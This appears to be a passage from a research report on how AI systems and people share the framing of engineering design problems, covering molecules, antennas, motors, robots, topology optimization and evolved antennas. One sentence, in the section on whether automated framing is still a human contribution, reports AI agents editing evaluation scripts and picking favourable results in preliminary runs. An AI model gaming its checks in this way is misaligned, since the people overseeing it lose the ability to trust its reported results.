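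For the antibiotic task, Du and colleagues had chemical suppliers make the system's top 28 molecules. Four stopped more than 80 percent of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four also showed minimal toxicity to two human cell lines at its effective dose. That molecule differs greatly from all known antibiotics, but it needed the full 128 micrograms per millilitre. It would have to become more potent and enter bacteria more easily before it could become a drug.

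The laboratory also tested 24 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) designed to attach to PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Three of them bound to it, with half-saturation at concentrations of 300 to 400 nanomolar. SAGA's weighted combination of scores separated these three from the other 21 with p = 0.03, while no single standard computed score separated them significantly. This result is weak evidence because there were only three binders and many scores to compare.

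Few studies of automated framing can offer real molecules with real effects, as this one does. But the laboratory tested only SAGA's designs, so we can't tell from the results how much the outer loop contributed. The researchers could have measured this by also testing a batch designed by the inner loop alone.

### From written requirements to formulas

Engineers often begin with requirements in ordinary language, which somebody has to translate into objectives and constraints. Typical requirements for a filtering antenna are efficient radiation in one frequency band, very little in the bands on either side, and two narrow dips where the antenna radiates almost nothing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design*, trained small language models to do this translation.

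Running a full antenna optimization to check each formula would take too much computation, so they test formulas on a set of curves from earlier simulations. Each curve shows how efficiently one antenna radiates at each frequency. For an objective, the score is the rank correlation between the formula's ordering of the antennas and a reference ordering. For a constraint, it is the share of antennas that the formula correctly classifies as acceptable or not. The overall score is the average of the two.

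On 300 sets of requirements, the best of the trained models scored 0.798, compared with 0.225 for the same model before training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model with no special training, scored 0.792, and GPT-4o scored 0.665. For the constraints, a score of 0.8 means that the formulas misclassified about one antenna in five, not that 80 percent of the formulations were right. A single wrong constraint can spoil a design.

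The method uses a language model to produce reference orderings, so people need to check the model's rankings too. Li and colleagues asked human evaluators to rank 15 antennas for each of 30 sets of requirements. The human rankings correlated with those of three language models at 0.80 to 0.83. That is good agreement, but the remaining error is about as large as the error in the formulas.

A formula can also state the requirements correctly and still make the search slow. The same group took up this problem a year later in *Search Hardness-Aware LLM-Based Problem Formulation for Expensive Simulation-Driven Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their system, SHA-PF, starts with 100 simulated antennas and has a language model note which requirements each one meets. It then looks for a combination of requirements that few antennas meet but that is clearly better than what many others achieve.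 To find it, the system divides the number of antennas with each combination by the number they outdo, and chooses the lowest ratio. A combination shared by 2 antennas that outdo 50 others has a ratio of 0.04, so it would be chosen over one shared by 30 antennas that outdo 40, which has a ratio of 0.75. The language model writes and revises formulas over many rounds, and the system favors those that rank the antennas with the chosen combination above the rest.

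The table shows how many of five antenna tasks each formulation solved within 200 further simulations (300 in all). SCBO, CEBO and DSI are three existing optimizers for problems where only a few tests are practical.

| Formulation | Optimizer | Tasks solved (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert, version A | SCBO | 0 |
| Human expert, version B | SCBO | 0 |
| Language model's first answer, version A | SCBO | 2 |
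| Language model's first answer, version B | SCBO | 0 |
| SHA-PF | SCBO | 5 |
| SHA-PF | CEBO | 4 |
| SHA-PF | DSI | 3 |
| SHA-PF with a randomly chosen combination | SCBO | 3 |
| SHA-PF without the repair step | SCBO | 0 |

Changing the formulation while keeping the optimizer fixed raised the number of solved tasks from 0–2 to 5, while changing the optimizer under SHA-PF's formulation moved it between 3 and 5. This is among the clearest evidence that an objective's formulation can matter more than the optimizer, even when all the formulations are meant to express the same requirements. SHA-PF solved one task after 10 simulations.

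The human experts' failure needs qualification because they wrote their formulas from the requirements alone, while SHA-PF adapted its formulas to the results of 100 simulations. In practice, an engineer whose first formula failed would look at the results and write another. The comparison is therefore between a person's first draft and a machine's revised draft. The last row of the table supports this reading, because the machine's drafts failed on every task when Li and colleagues removed the step in which a second language model compares the formula with the requirements and corrects it. Drafts often ran without errors but left out a frequency band or reversed a constraint. No person checked the corrected formulas during the process. Instead, the check was whether each simulated antenna met all the requirements.

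Other systems rely on an engineer to catch mistakes. In *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization Using an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach* (Han, Yang and Kang, 2026), a language model leads the engineer through choosing the objective, the part to redesign, the variables, the constraints and the number of trial designs for an electric motor. It consults a motor textbook and suggests options, and the engineer accepts or changes each one. Han and colleagues call the workflow fully autonomous, but a person confirms every major choice in the framing.

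They tested the model's knowledge with 90 questions based on the textbook. Access to the book raised its accuracy from 43 to 77 percent on calculations and from 47 to 80 percent on concepts. The test is indirect because a model could answer such questions well and still recommend the wrong objective for a particular motor.

The system did one part of the framing without a person. The user in this trial had no reliable ranges for the motor's twelve dimensions, and only 28 percent of the first 100 geometries were physically possible. The rest had faults such as magnets overlapping with holes. The system worked out which dimensions caused the failures, narrowed their ranges and tried again. After three rounds, 84 percent were possible. But a narrower search space also excludes some workable motors, and the percentage doesn't show whether the best one remained in it.

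### When two sound formulations disagree

All these tests measure whether the machine finds the correct formulation, which assumes that one exists. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The task is to choose parts from catalogues for two robots, a small quadcopter and a wheeled robot that follows a line. The wheeled robot alone allows about 2 × 10¹³ combinations. GPT-5.5 drafts equations linking the parts to weight, speed, battery life and cost. A designer corrects the draft, and a conventional solver finds the best combinations.

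The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to pick the parts directly, 30 times. Of the 30 designs, 23 broke at least one constraint in the finished equations. The other 7 used parts with missing data, so nobody could confirm that they would work. The language model was much more useful for framing the problem than for solving it, at least when it had no solver. The test favours the finished equations, since they were also used to judge the designs.

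For the wheeled robot, an expert independently wrote another set of equations from the same requirements and catalogues. Each set produced a list of optimal designs, and Wilhelm and colleagues checked each list against the other set's constraints. Only 29 of the expert's 69 designs met all the AI-assisted constraints, and only 7 of the 34 AI-assisted designs met all of the expert's. The two sets differed most on battery life. The AI-assisted set allowed for losses and counted only part of the battery's listed energy as usable, while the expert's counted all of it.

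Neither version is simply wrong, and the written requirements don't determine which one to use. The designer's revisions had a similar effect. Of 43 designs that were optimal under an early version of the AI-assisted equations, 19 broke the constraints of the final version, and the other 24 were no longer optimal. The revisions included drag at the robot's rear contact point, more conservative constants and corrections based on earlier physical observations. A language model can suggest that friction matters, but somebody has to measure the friction on this particular robot.

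### Whether automated framing is still a human contribution

People wrote fewer of the objectives in these experiments, but they decided what would count as success in every experiment. Zhang and colleagues chose reach as the measure and fixed the test schedule. They kept both out of the agents' control because, in preliminary runs with fewer restrictions, the agents had edited the evaluation scripts, selected favourable results and drifted away from the goal. SHA-PF wrote its own objectives, but people had set the thresholds an antenna had to meet.

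The scientists who used SAGA supplied a goal in words, the first objectives, the starting candidates and the measures for the final evaluation. For the nanobodies, they also supplied a standard protein framework in which the system could redesign three loops, and they specified where on PD-L1 those loops should attach. Du and colleagues acknowledge that SAGA needs objectives a computer can calculate and that the stated goal usually fixes the search space in advance.

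The machine-written parts also borrow from earlier human framing. When SAGA proposed objectives for hard materials, it chose Vickers hardness and the Pugh ratio, two established measures in materials science, and searched for published methods to compute them. In the 3-SAT experiment, the language model had access to the expert's formula while it wrote its own objectives. The goal statement also included a warning about solvers that do well on small problems and fail on large ones. People had developed those measures before these projects, so the work of developing them isn't counted in the projects' working hours.

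An AI-written objective, like the AI-built network search spaces, frames the problem for the inner loop, but from the point of view of the scientist who typed in the goal, it is itself a product of search. Framing can therefore account for most of a gain, as it did with the antennas, even when people contribute only the requirements and the test.

That remaining part is hard to automate by the same means. Zhang and colleagues observe that a higher-level objective for choosing objectives would also have to be specified, which moves the problem up one level. Du and colleagues describe a future version of SAGA that would work at this next level. Given a request for a drug against a certain disease, it would choose whether to look for a small molecule, a nanobody or a strand of DNA or RNA. People would then no longer choose the search space, but they would still choose the disease and decide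 what evidence shows that the drug works.

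## Structural parts and the engineers who specify them

Engineers who let a computer shape a bracket, beam or frame mostly use *topology optimization*. They define a block of space, the forces on the part and the places where it attaches to something else, and the software calculates where in the block to put material. Software companies now sell the method as "generative design", which *Integrating Deep Learning into CAD/CAE System* (2020) describes as a rebranding.

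The commercial tools also take over a little of the framing. According to *Generative Design by Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Autodesk's tool repeats the optimization for many combinations of material and manufacturing method. Somebody who knows what the part is for still has to specify the loads and supports.

### The standard problem

The software divides the block into N small elements, usually squares or cubes, and gives each element a density xₑ, where 1 means solid and 0 means empty. In essentially the form given by Sigmund (2001), in *A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab*, the problem is to

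minimize f·u

subject to K(x)u = f,

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≤ V,

0 ≤ xₑ ≤ 1 for every element.

The vector f lists the forces at the corners of the elements, and u lists how far those corners move. K(x) is the stiffness matrix, and K(x)u = f applies the spring rule, that force equals stiffness times displacement, to the whole structure. Engineers call the objective f·u the *compliance*. It is the sum of each force times the movement in that force's direction, so a stiff part has a low compliance. V is the maximum amount of material the design can use.

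Factories cannot easily make half-dense metal, so the program discourages intermediate densities by making an element's stiffness proportional to the cube of its density. At density 0.5, an element uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of the stiffness.

The program starts with the material spread evenly and calculates the displacements. It uses these to calculate the slope of the compliance with respect to every element's density at once, −3xₑ²(uₑ·k₀uₑ), where xₑ is the element's density, uₑ contains the displacements of its corners and k₀ is the stiffness of a solid element. It smooths these slopes over neighbouring elements to prevent overly fine detail, moves material to the elements where it reduces compliance most, and repeats until the densities hardly change.

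People supply the following inputs.

| Input | Place in the problem |
|---|---|
| Loads | The entries of f |
| Supports | The corners whose displacement must be zero |
| Design region and keep-out regions | Which elements exist, and which must stay empty, for example to let a pipe through |
| Material | The stiffness values in K |
| Material budget | V |
| Manufacturing rules | Extra constraints, such as a smallest feature size |

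Most of these take little typing. In Sigmund's 99-line program, one line sets the load and the next sets the supports. Rewriting those two lines turns a beam that rests on its ends into a cantilever, a beam that sticks out from a wall. Adding a second load takes three more lines and small changes to four others.

### Gradient-based against evolutionary search

Real metal is either present or absent, so allowing densities between 0 and 1 reformulates the problem. The search then takes much less computation, because the optimizer can calculate how a small change in density would affect performance, which it can't do with a yes-or-no choice.

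Ten years after the 99-line program, Sigmund (2011), in *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization*, measured how much less computation the gradient-based method needed than a non-gradient one. The test case was a cantilever on a grid of 24 by 12 elements, half of them solid. Wu and Tseng had published results for it in 2010, using an evolutionary algorithm that chose whether to fill each element. Sigmund ran the gradient-based method on the same case and rounded the final densities to 0 or 1.

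| Search | Choices to make | Simulations | Compliance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 288 | 19,800 | 65.79 |
| Evolutionary, symmetric designs only | 144 | 15,730 | 64.25 |
| Gradient-based | 288 | 60 | 64.18 |

The gradient-based design is only 0.1 percent better than the best evolutionary one, but it took about 260 times fewer simulations. If each simulation lasted a minute, the gradient-based search would take an hour and the evolutionary search 11 days. An engineer whose software doesn't calculate gradients could still estimate them by changing one density at a time, which would take 17,340 simulations by Sigmund's count.

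The evolutionary results also show that human framing made up for a weak search. The space of 288 choices contains every symmetric design, so a perfect search would do at least as well there as in the smaller space of only symmetric designs. The evolutionary algorithm did worse in the larger space, so restricting it to symmetric designs helped.

On larger grids, whether the problem can be solved at all depends on the search method. With half the elements solid, a grid of 144 elements allows about 10⁴² designs, and a grid of 1,000 allows about 10²⁹⁹. Sigmund considers 1,000 elements the minimum for a flat part, because coarser grids represent the physics badly. The gradient-based method needed only 42 rounds on a grid of 20,000 elements. On a grid of 80,000 elements, with finer details allowed, it found a cantilever about 3 percent stiffer than the 20,000-element design. Allowing finer detail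 changes the framing, but an evolutionary search of this kind could not have taken advantage of it.

In optics, *Compact 200 line MATLAB code for inverse design in photonics* (2020) reports a similar ratio, with 208 evaluations for a gradient-based method and 27,600 for a genetic algorithm on standard settings. Gradients are less useful when a tiny design change makes the score jump or when the search often gets stuck at poor designs. *Gradient-free neural topology optimization* (2024) explores methods that don't use gradients for such problems, with the goal of designing fracture-resistant parts.

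### One sideways load

Engineers have a fast and reliable search for ordinary stiffness problems. But it finds the best part only for the loads someone entered, and a missing load can change the best shape completely.

Suppose a bracket has to hold a weight at a point one unit below a ceiling. The designer can distribute a fixed amount of material among three bars, one vertical and one on each side sloping up to the ceiling at 45 degrees. If the weight is the only load, the best design puts all the material into the vertical bar. In suitable units, its compliance is 1.

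In this simple model, a vertical bar has no resistance to a sideways push, so the slightest push would make the compliance infinite. Now let a share D of the material go into the sloping bars, half into each. A bar's stiffness along its length is proportional to its volume divided by the square of its length, so the bracket's vertical stiffness is 1 − 3D/4 and its sideways stiffness is D/4. If the engineer adds a sideways load one tenth as large as the weight, as a separate load case, and minimizes the sum of the two compliances, the objective becomes

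1/(1 − 3D/4) + 0.01/(D/4).

This is lowest at D ≈ 0.20, where the single rod has become a three-legged bracket with a fifth of its material in the sloping legs. The bracket deflects 17 percent more than the rod under the weight alone, but it can withstand the sideways load. If the sideways load equals the weight, 85 percent of the material goes into the sloping legs.

*On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads* (Kočvara, 2013) quotes an engineer whose company always tests loads tilted by up to 30 degrees as well as the nominal ones. Kočvara's method automates this practice, though people still decide how far the loads may vary. It calculates which small change in a load would harm the current design most, adds the changed load to the problem and optimizes again. In one example, the first design was a single horizontal bar. With one added load, the new design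 was still 2.25 times as compliant in the worst case as under the planned loads, but adding a second load made it robust.

The same weakness appears in more realistic simulations. *Finite Strain Robust Topology Optimization Considering Multiple Uncertainties* (2025) compares a design optimized for one exact load with three that allow for uncertainty. Under a downward force of 90 newtons and a sideways force of only 5 newtons, the single-load design deformed the most.

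### Incomplete descriptions

People also leave inputs other than loads vague. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, collected 36 problems from research papers. Each problem left out some detail, such as the exact position of a load or the width of a support. They listed the plausible readings of each problem, 134 in all, and computed a good design for each reading. A design failed a reading if it broke that reading's constraints or was more than 5 percent more compliant than the best design they had found for it.

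In 26 of the 36 problems, the design for the most obvious reading of the problem failed under at least one other reading. This failure does not show up during optimization, because the optimizer converges just as well on the wrong problem.

Many missing details did not matter, however. In one problem, the height and width of a load were both unclear. With neither known, the best available design was up to 671 percent more compliant than it should have been under some reading. Knowing the height reduced this excess to 0.06 percent, while knowing the width made no difference. Yang and Wang's program uses such calculations to decide when a question is necessary. In simulations that treated each reading in turn as the intended one, it asked 105 questions, compared with 188 for a program that asked about every detail. Neither count includes questions about the direction of a load or the material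 budget, which both programs always asked.

Yang and Wang wrote the lists of readings themselves, and people writing research papers may leave out different details than engineers in industry do. But the results suggest that framing matters mainly for a few inputs, and that it is hard to tell which ones without computing some designs.

### Twenty designers and one solver

Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, observed how well people supply these inputs. They recruited 20 designers with a background in mechanical engineering who knew Autodesk's Fusion 360 software but had never used its generative design tool. All received the same brief, to design a light, strong bracket connecting a ship's engine to a damper.

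The participants had to enter the loads, the fixed points, the spaces to keep clear and the permitted materials and manufacturing methods. The solver then ran for 30 minutes and produced around 20 designs, from which each participant chose three. The researchers scored the best of the three, giving one point each for passing a simulated structural test, correct loads, a reasonable mass, clear bolt holes and an acceptable size.

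Five participants worked without support. The other 15 heard a computer voice that they took for an AI assistant, although a hidden person was typing its messages. Five of them heard only questions, such as which side of the bracket held the engine's weight. Another five also heard suggestions and prompts to plan and sketch. For the last five, an expert from Autodesk decided how to help. The helpers were not supposed to tell anyone directly what to do.

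| | Without support (5 people) | With support (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the loads correctly | 0 | 8 |
| Part passed the structural test | 0 | 11 |
| Mean score (of 5) | 1.0 | 3.5 |

One of the five points is for correct loads, so the score partly measures the framing itself. Without that point, the means are 1.0 and 3.0 out of 4. All eight people who set the loads correctly got a part that passed the structural test. Only three of the 12 who set them incorrectly did, and two of those three parts had an unreasonable mass.

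Some of the errors were simple. One participant put the forces and the fixed points on the wrong sides, and another applied a force to a fixed surface, where it had no effect. A third remembered, after a question about assumptions, that a bracket on a ship "has to survive lateral loads and not just ground loads". This was the same kind of omission as in the ceiling example.

Help did not always work. The participant who had fixed the loaded surface explained the reasoning when asked and became more convinced of it. Another had set the loads correctly but changed them for the worse after being asked what would happen if they were wrong. Two participants never managed to correct their loads, even after the voice pointed out the problem.

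The groups are too small to rank the three kinds of support, which averaged 4.0 for questions alone, 3.2 for planning and suggestions, and 3.4 for the experts. Many participants had little industry experience, and some of the help was about operating the software. When Gmeiner and colleagues piloted the task, engineers from their own university and an experienced user of the tool all completed it unaided, so the unsupported group's failure rate applies to beginners.

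The study also can't separate the contributions of framing and search, because everyone used the same solver. It shows that wrong loads can ruin the result of a good search, but not how much better the result gets when the framing is excellent rather than merely correct.

The result is consistent with the group's earlier study, *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues, 2023). In that study, trained designers learning two AI-based tools struggled to communicate their goals and to understand and adjust the results. Most of the designs submitted for the same engine bracket were unusable because they were too weak, too heavy or too large, or left too little room around the bolts.

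### Many designers and one brief

A public competition in 2013 came close to the reverse test, because all the designers had the same brief and were free to search as they liked. General Electric (GE) and GrabCAD, an online community of engineers, asked for a lighter version of a bracket for lifting jet engines.

GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge* required the part to fit within the original bracket's outline, keep its bolt holes, be made of a particular titanium alloy, and have walls at least 0.05 inches thick. It had to withstand loads of 8,000 pounds upward, 8,500 pounds horizontally, and 9,500 pounds at 42 degrees from the vertical, as well as a twisting load. The lightest designs that met all the requirements would win.

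GE (2013) reports in *Jet Engine Bracket from Indonesia Wins 3D Printing Challenge* that people from 56 countries submitted nearly 700 designs. GE printed ten finalists in metal and loaded them in a testing machine, where one failed. The winner, Indonesian engineer M Arie Kurniawan, had reduced the bracket's mass by 84 percent, from 2,033 to 327 grams, when GE had asked for 30 percent. Kurniawan started from an H-beam shape because it can carry both vertical and horizontal loads.

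The 84 percent is GE's own figure, and part of the saving came from a change in framing. The original bracket suited conventional manufacturing, but the competition allowed any shape a 3D printer could make. The published requirements also contain no safety factor, although an entrant asked about one. If the original had a generous safety margin, removing it would also account for some of the saving.

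Comparing the entries with one another avoids the problem of the old baseline. In *SimJEB*, Whalen, Beyene and Mueller (2021) cleaned up 381 of the designs and simulated them under the four loads. They sorted the designs, which varied widely in mass and stiffness, into six families (block, flat, arch, butterfly, beam and other). Each family included at least one design that no other entry beat on both mass and stiffness.

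The brief therefore left open both the general shape and the quality of the result. Whalen and colleagues cite an estimate that the entrants spent 14 person-years in total. Most of that work was what this report calls search, and people did it, with or without optimization software. Human work can matter a great deal after the framing is complete, as Kurniawan's choice of the H-beam did.

Whalen and colleagues mention four later studies that tested topology optimization methods on the competition's outline and loads. Designs from these methods are hard to compare fairly with Kurniawan's bracket because the goals differ. Competitors had to design the lightest part in which the stress would not exceed the metal's strength, while the standard topology optimization problem is to find the stiffest part with a given amount of material. The stiffest part may still have a small spot where the stress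 is too high, and a part can be strong enough without being especially stiff.

AI agents have also worked to fixed briefs. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, wrote 50 briefs with exact numerical requirements and automatic tests. One is for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle that must survive specified impacts and a rollover. In 400 first attempts, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no design that met every requirement.

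In a longer trial, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each design and could see which tests it had failed before revising. It met all the requirements in 9 of the 50 cases. On average, it met 60.5 percent of the requirements, compared with 38.8 percent after two attempts. The briefs and tests stayed the same, so the improvement came from more search with feedback. Newer models may do better, but in this trial a complete and precise framing was far from sufficient.

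### Revising the problem after seeing results

Even GE's brief had to be revised. The organizers added the metal's yield strength and the instruction to aim for the lightest design in response to entrants' questions. One entrant noticed that the angle of the third load in the diagram did not match its label. The organizers first changed the label to 30 degrees from the horizontal, then corrected it to 42 degrees from the vertical. The second change reduced the horizontal part of the 9,500-pound load from about 8,200 pounds to about 6,400, which was enough to alter the best shape.

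Other errors appear only when the computer returns a design. In the study by Gmeiner and colleagues, one participant saw that the parts looked weak but did not know why. When asked why the solver might have produced such shapes, the participant realized that the forces were wrong and corrected them. One of the Autodesk experts treated bulky results as a sign that someone had applied the full load to every surface instead of dividing it among them.

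Parmee (2002), in *Improving problem definition through interactive evolutionary computation*, argues that early in a project, the main use of a search is to help designers learn about the problem. They then change the variables, limits and objectives based on the results. Parmee compares this to house-hunting, in which a family may relax its firm maximum price after seeing what is for sale.

In an earlier project of Parmee's on cooling holes for turbine blades, an evolutionary algorithm looked for designs that needed little cooling air. A second program then rated the good designs by rules developed with engineers at Rolls-Royce. These rules covered factors the first objective had left out: ease of manufacture, choice of material and the company's own capabilities. Parmee expects the design space that yields the final solution to differ considerably from the initial one, but doesn't report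 how often this happens.

*TopoStyle* (2026) describes long solving and checking cycles as an obstacle to rapid iteration in topology optimization. In the bracket study, the solver took 30 minutes, so participants had to take a break before they could see whether their inputs had worked.

The evidence on how much time designers spend on set-up comes mainly from individual projects. *Creative collaboration with interactive evolutionary algorithms* (Uusitalo, Kantosalo and colleagues, 2024) describes an industrial designer's record of designing a hanging lamp with software that bred variations for the designer to choose from. The first phase lasted 11 weeks and included defining the range of possible lamps. Turning the results into physical prototypes took another six weeks. These are calendar weeks, partly spent on a personal project, and a lamp has fewer strict requirements than an engine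 bracket. The record still suggests that describing the possible designs can be a large part of the work.

*Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026), a case study of a small satellite's frame, concludes that engineers must weigh the mass they expect to save against the time needed to set up and run the optimization. It reports a clear benefit for brainstorming but also obstacles to wider use, including the difficulty of manufacturing and measuring the resulting shapes.

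People can also choose badly among the designs a search returns. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students to pick the best design from sets of AI-generated drones for a job such as monitoring wildfires. The students chose most accurately when they saw only the performance figures. Adding pictures made their choices worse, partly because they preferred drones that looked conventional and symmetrical.

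## Antennas, circuits and chip layouts: records of designs that were built or tested

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites with bent-wire antennas that an evolutionary algorithm had shaped. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, call the design the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Unlike the bracket designers, these engineers were not the subject of a controlled study, but they described their set-up in unusual detail, so we can work out what they decided and what they left to the algorithm.

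### What the antenna had to do

Each Space Technology 5 (ST5) satellite was about half a metre across and carried one antenna on top and one underneath. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the main requirements.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | 8,470 MHz to transmit, 7,209.125 MHz to receive |
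| Gain between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis | at least 0 dBic |
| Standing wave ratio | below 1.2 transmitting, below 1.5 receiving |
| Size | less than 15.24 cm wide and 15.24 cm high |
| Mass | less than 165 g |

Gain measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. A gain of 0 dBic matches an ideal antenna that sends circularly polarized waves equally in all directions. The standing wave ratio measures how much of the signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna. At a ratio of 1 nothing bounces back, and at 1.2 less than 1 percent of the power does. The hard part was covering a wide range of angles and two well-separated frequencies with one small antenna.

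### Two descriptions of an arm

The team drew on its experience with wire antennas and restricted the search to monopoles with four identical arms. A monopole is a wire antenna that stands on a metal surface. The algorithm designed one arm, and the program made three copies, each turned by a further 90 degrees. The team also specified the short wire at the base that feeds the arms.

Lohn and colleagues described the arm in two ways and ran a separate algorithm for each. The simpler description treats the arm as a chain of four straight segments and gives three coordinates for the end of each, 12 numbers in all. In the other, a small program draws the arm. One command adds a wire of a given length and radius, and three others turn the drawing direction around the x, y or z axis. The program can fork, so the arm can branch. The evolved programs had up to a dozen turns in a row where two would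 have been enough.

For the branching arms, the algorithm minimized a product of three terms:

F = vswr × gain × outlier.

The term *vswr* is the product of the standing wave ratios at the two frequencies, with an extra penalty if the transmitting ratio exceeds 1.15 or the receiving ratio exceeds 1.25. Values below 1.1 count as 1.1, because the team saw no use in improving them. The other two terms use the gain in about 800 directions. *Gain* is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic, and *outlier* is 1 plus a tenth of the number of directions where the gain is below about zero.

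A perfect antenna scores 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If the gain drops to −0.5 dBic in ten directions, each falls short by 1, so *gain* and *outlier* both rise to 2 and the score becomes 1.21 × 2 × 2 = 4.84.

These formulas contain several engineering judgements. The target gain was 0.5 dBic rather than the required 0, to leave a margin for errors in the simulation. To allow for imprecise manufacturing, the program simulated each design several times with slightly altered angles and wire thicknesses and kept the worst score. The algorithm for unbranched arms had a different objective, which left out the standing wave ratio and penalized gains below 3 dBic.

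In the runs that Lohn and colleagues report, the team evaluated designs with a standard antenna simulator but replaced the spacecraft with an infinite metal plane, because simulating the whole craft took too long. They then checked good designs on a plate of the same size and shape as the satellite's top. A NASA web page, by contrast, describes the software as designing the antenna as if it were bolted to the spacecraft.

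NASA built the best antenna from each algorithm. Lohn and colleagues call the branching antenna fully compliant, although its measured standing wave ratios were slightly over the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would correct the ratios.

### The orbit changes

While that antenna was going through its flight tests, the mission switched to a different launch vehicle and a much lower orbit. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from its axis. The four-armed design could not provide even this weak signal, which is about a third as strong as that of the ideal antenna.

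No four-armed antenna of this type could have met the new requirement, however long the search ran, because its symmetry prevents it from radiating straight up. Waves travelling in that direction come only from the horizontal part of the currents in the arms. If one arm contributes a horizontal vector (a, b), its three rotated copies contribute (−b, a), (−a, −b) and (b, −a), and the four add up to zero. Bending the arm differently changes a and b but not the sum.

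The team therefore changed the search space to antennas with a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been difficult to build accurately.

The team also changed the objective. The satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, so the signal had to stay even all the way round, and the team replaced the *outlier* term with one for smoothness. They gave the *gain* term a separate target, lower limit and weight for each angle from the axis. For most angles, the target was 2 dBic and the limit was 0 dBic. Before weighting, each decibel short of the target added 1 to the penalty, or 3 if it was below the limit, so a gain of 1 dBic received a penalty of 1 and a gain of −1 dBic received a penalty of 5. At the receiving frequency, the team gave directions within 35° of the axis a tenth of the weight of those between 40° and 80°.

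Changing the software and evolving the new antenna took less than a month. In their abstract, Hornby and colleagues attribute this speed to an adjusted fitness function (their term for the objective). But adjusting the fitness function alone would not have worked, because all the designs in the original design space had the same blind spot.

### What people chose and what surprised them

The evolved antennas look nothing like textbook antennas. On its web page, NASA compares the first one to a ball of unwound paper clips and quotes the project's leader, Jason Lohn, as saying, "No human would build an antenna as crazy as this." The table lists the origins of that antenna's features separately from those of the antenna that flew.

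| Feature | First antenna | Antenna that flew |
|---|---|---|
| Type of antenna | people: wire monopole | people: wire monopole |
| Number of arms | people: four identical ones | people: one |
| Branches | search, which people allowed to use them | people: none |
| Lengths and angles of the wires | search | search |

Apart from the branches of the first antenna, the strange features are in the last row. People chose an ordinary kind of antenna, and the search bent the wire in ways that made no visual sense to them. Doing that part by hand would have been slow. Bruce Blevins, whose laboratory built the competing antenna, estimated on the same web page that an experienced designer would need 12 years of full-time work to go through 100,000 designs, or about a quarter of an hour for each.

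The team's next antenna, for the NASA communications satellite TDRS-C, had a much more conventional overall form. People chose a row of wire crosses on a common axis and limited each cross after the first to between 80 and 120 percent of the size of the one before it. The search used up to about 25 million simulations in three stages. Most of the 23 finalists came very close to the specifications, but only one exceeded them. That design also met the requirements for two kinds of antenna that the mission had planned to build separately.

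Later projects have automated more of the set-up. *Versatile unsupervised design of antennas using flexible parameterization and computational intelligence methods* describes a method that needs only an antenna's specifications and uses the same settings for antennas with different functions. The researchers still chose the general class of antenna, flat antennas on a single layer of insulating material.

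### Comparison with the contractor's antenna

NASA had also hired New Mexico State University's Physical Science Laboratory to design an ST5 antenna by conventional methods. Its engineers worked independently and produced a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound into a spiral. Few computer-made designs can be compared so directly with a human one.

However, the two teams had different objectives. Besides its formal requirements, the mission had issued a "desired" gain pattern, with 2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°. The mission managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to this pattern, and the contractor designed a helix that did. As a result, the helix did not strictly meet the formal requirements. NASA's computer scientists aimed at the formal requirements and ignored the desired pattern.

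Published accounts disagree on how the evolved antennas compared with the contractor's helix. In their entry for an award, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the helix had failed to meet the mission requirements and theirs had met them, but did not mention that the managers had accepted the helix. The abstract in the same entry called the two antennas comparable in performance, as did their 2008 paper, *Human-competitive evolved antennas*. In 2011, Hornby and colleagues wrote that both of the first evolved antennas had outperformed the helix.

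In measurements on a model of the satellite, the evolved antennas were clearly more efficient than the helix. Efficiency was 38 percent with a helix on both top and bottom, 80 percent with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93 percent with two evolved antennas. But the contractor had designed the helix for the first orbit, and Linden and colleagues do not mention a redesign for the second. The satellites seem to have flown with one antenna of each type, since NASA launched three evolved antennas on three satellites and, according to a note in the bibliography entry for the 2011 paper, helices flew too. The 80 percent figure is therefore the relevant one for the mission.

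Linden and colleagues report that designing and building the evolved antenna took about three person-months, compared with about five for the helix. The earlier paper calls these figures estimates. They probably leave out most of the work on the software, because a NASA release carried by SpaceNews mentions two years of development and four computer scientists who wrote the program. If all four had worked on it full-time, that would be 96 person-months, though the true figure is probably lower. The contractor also used design software that other people had spent years writing. Three person-months is therefore the work required of a team that already has the software. Once the software existed, the second antenna took less than a month.

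### Koza's circuits

The computer scientist John Koza developed *genetic programming*, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs. The description of branching antenna arms is an example of this technique. Koza held that it could routinely invent things with little help from people, a broader claim than NASA's team made.

Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, list five preparatory steps that a person must perform.

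1. Choose the inputs and constants available to the programs.
2. Choose the basic functions from which the programs are built.
3. Write the fitness measure.
4. Set the parameters of the run, above all the size of the population.
5. Decide when to stop and how to pick the result.

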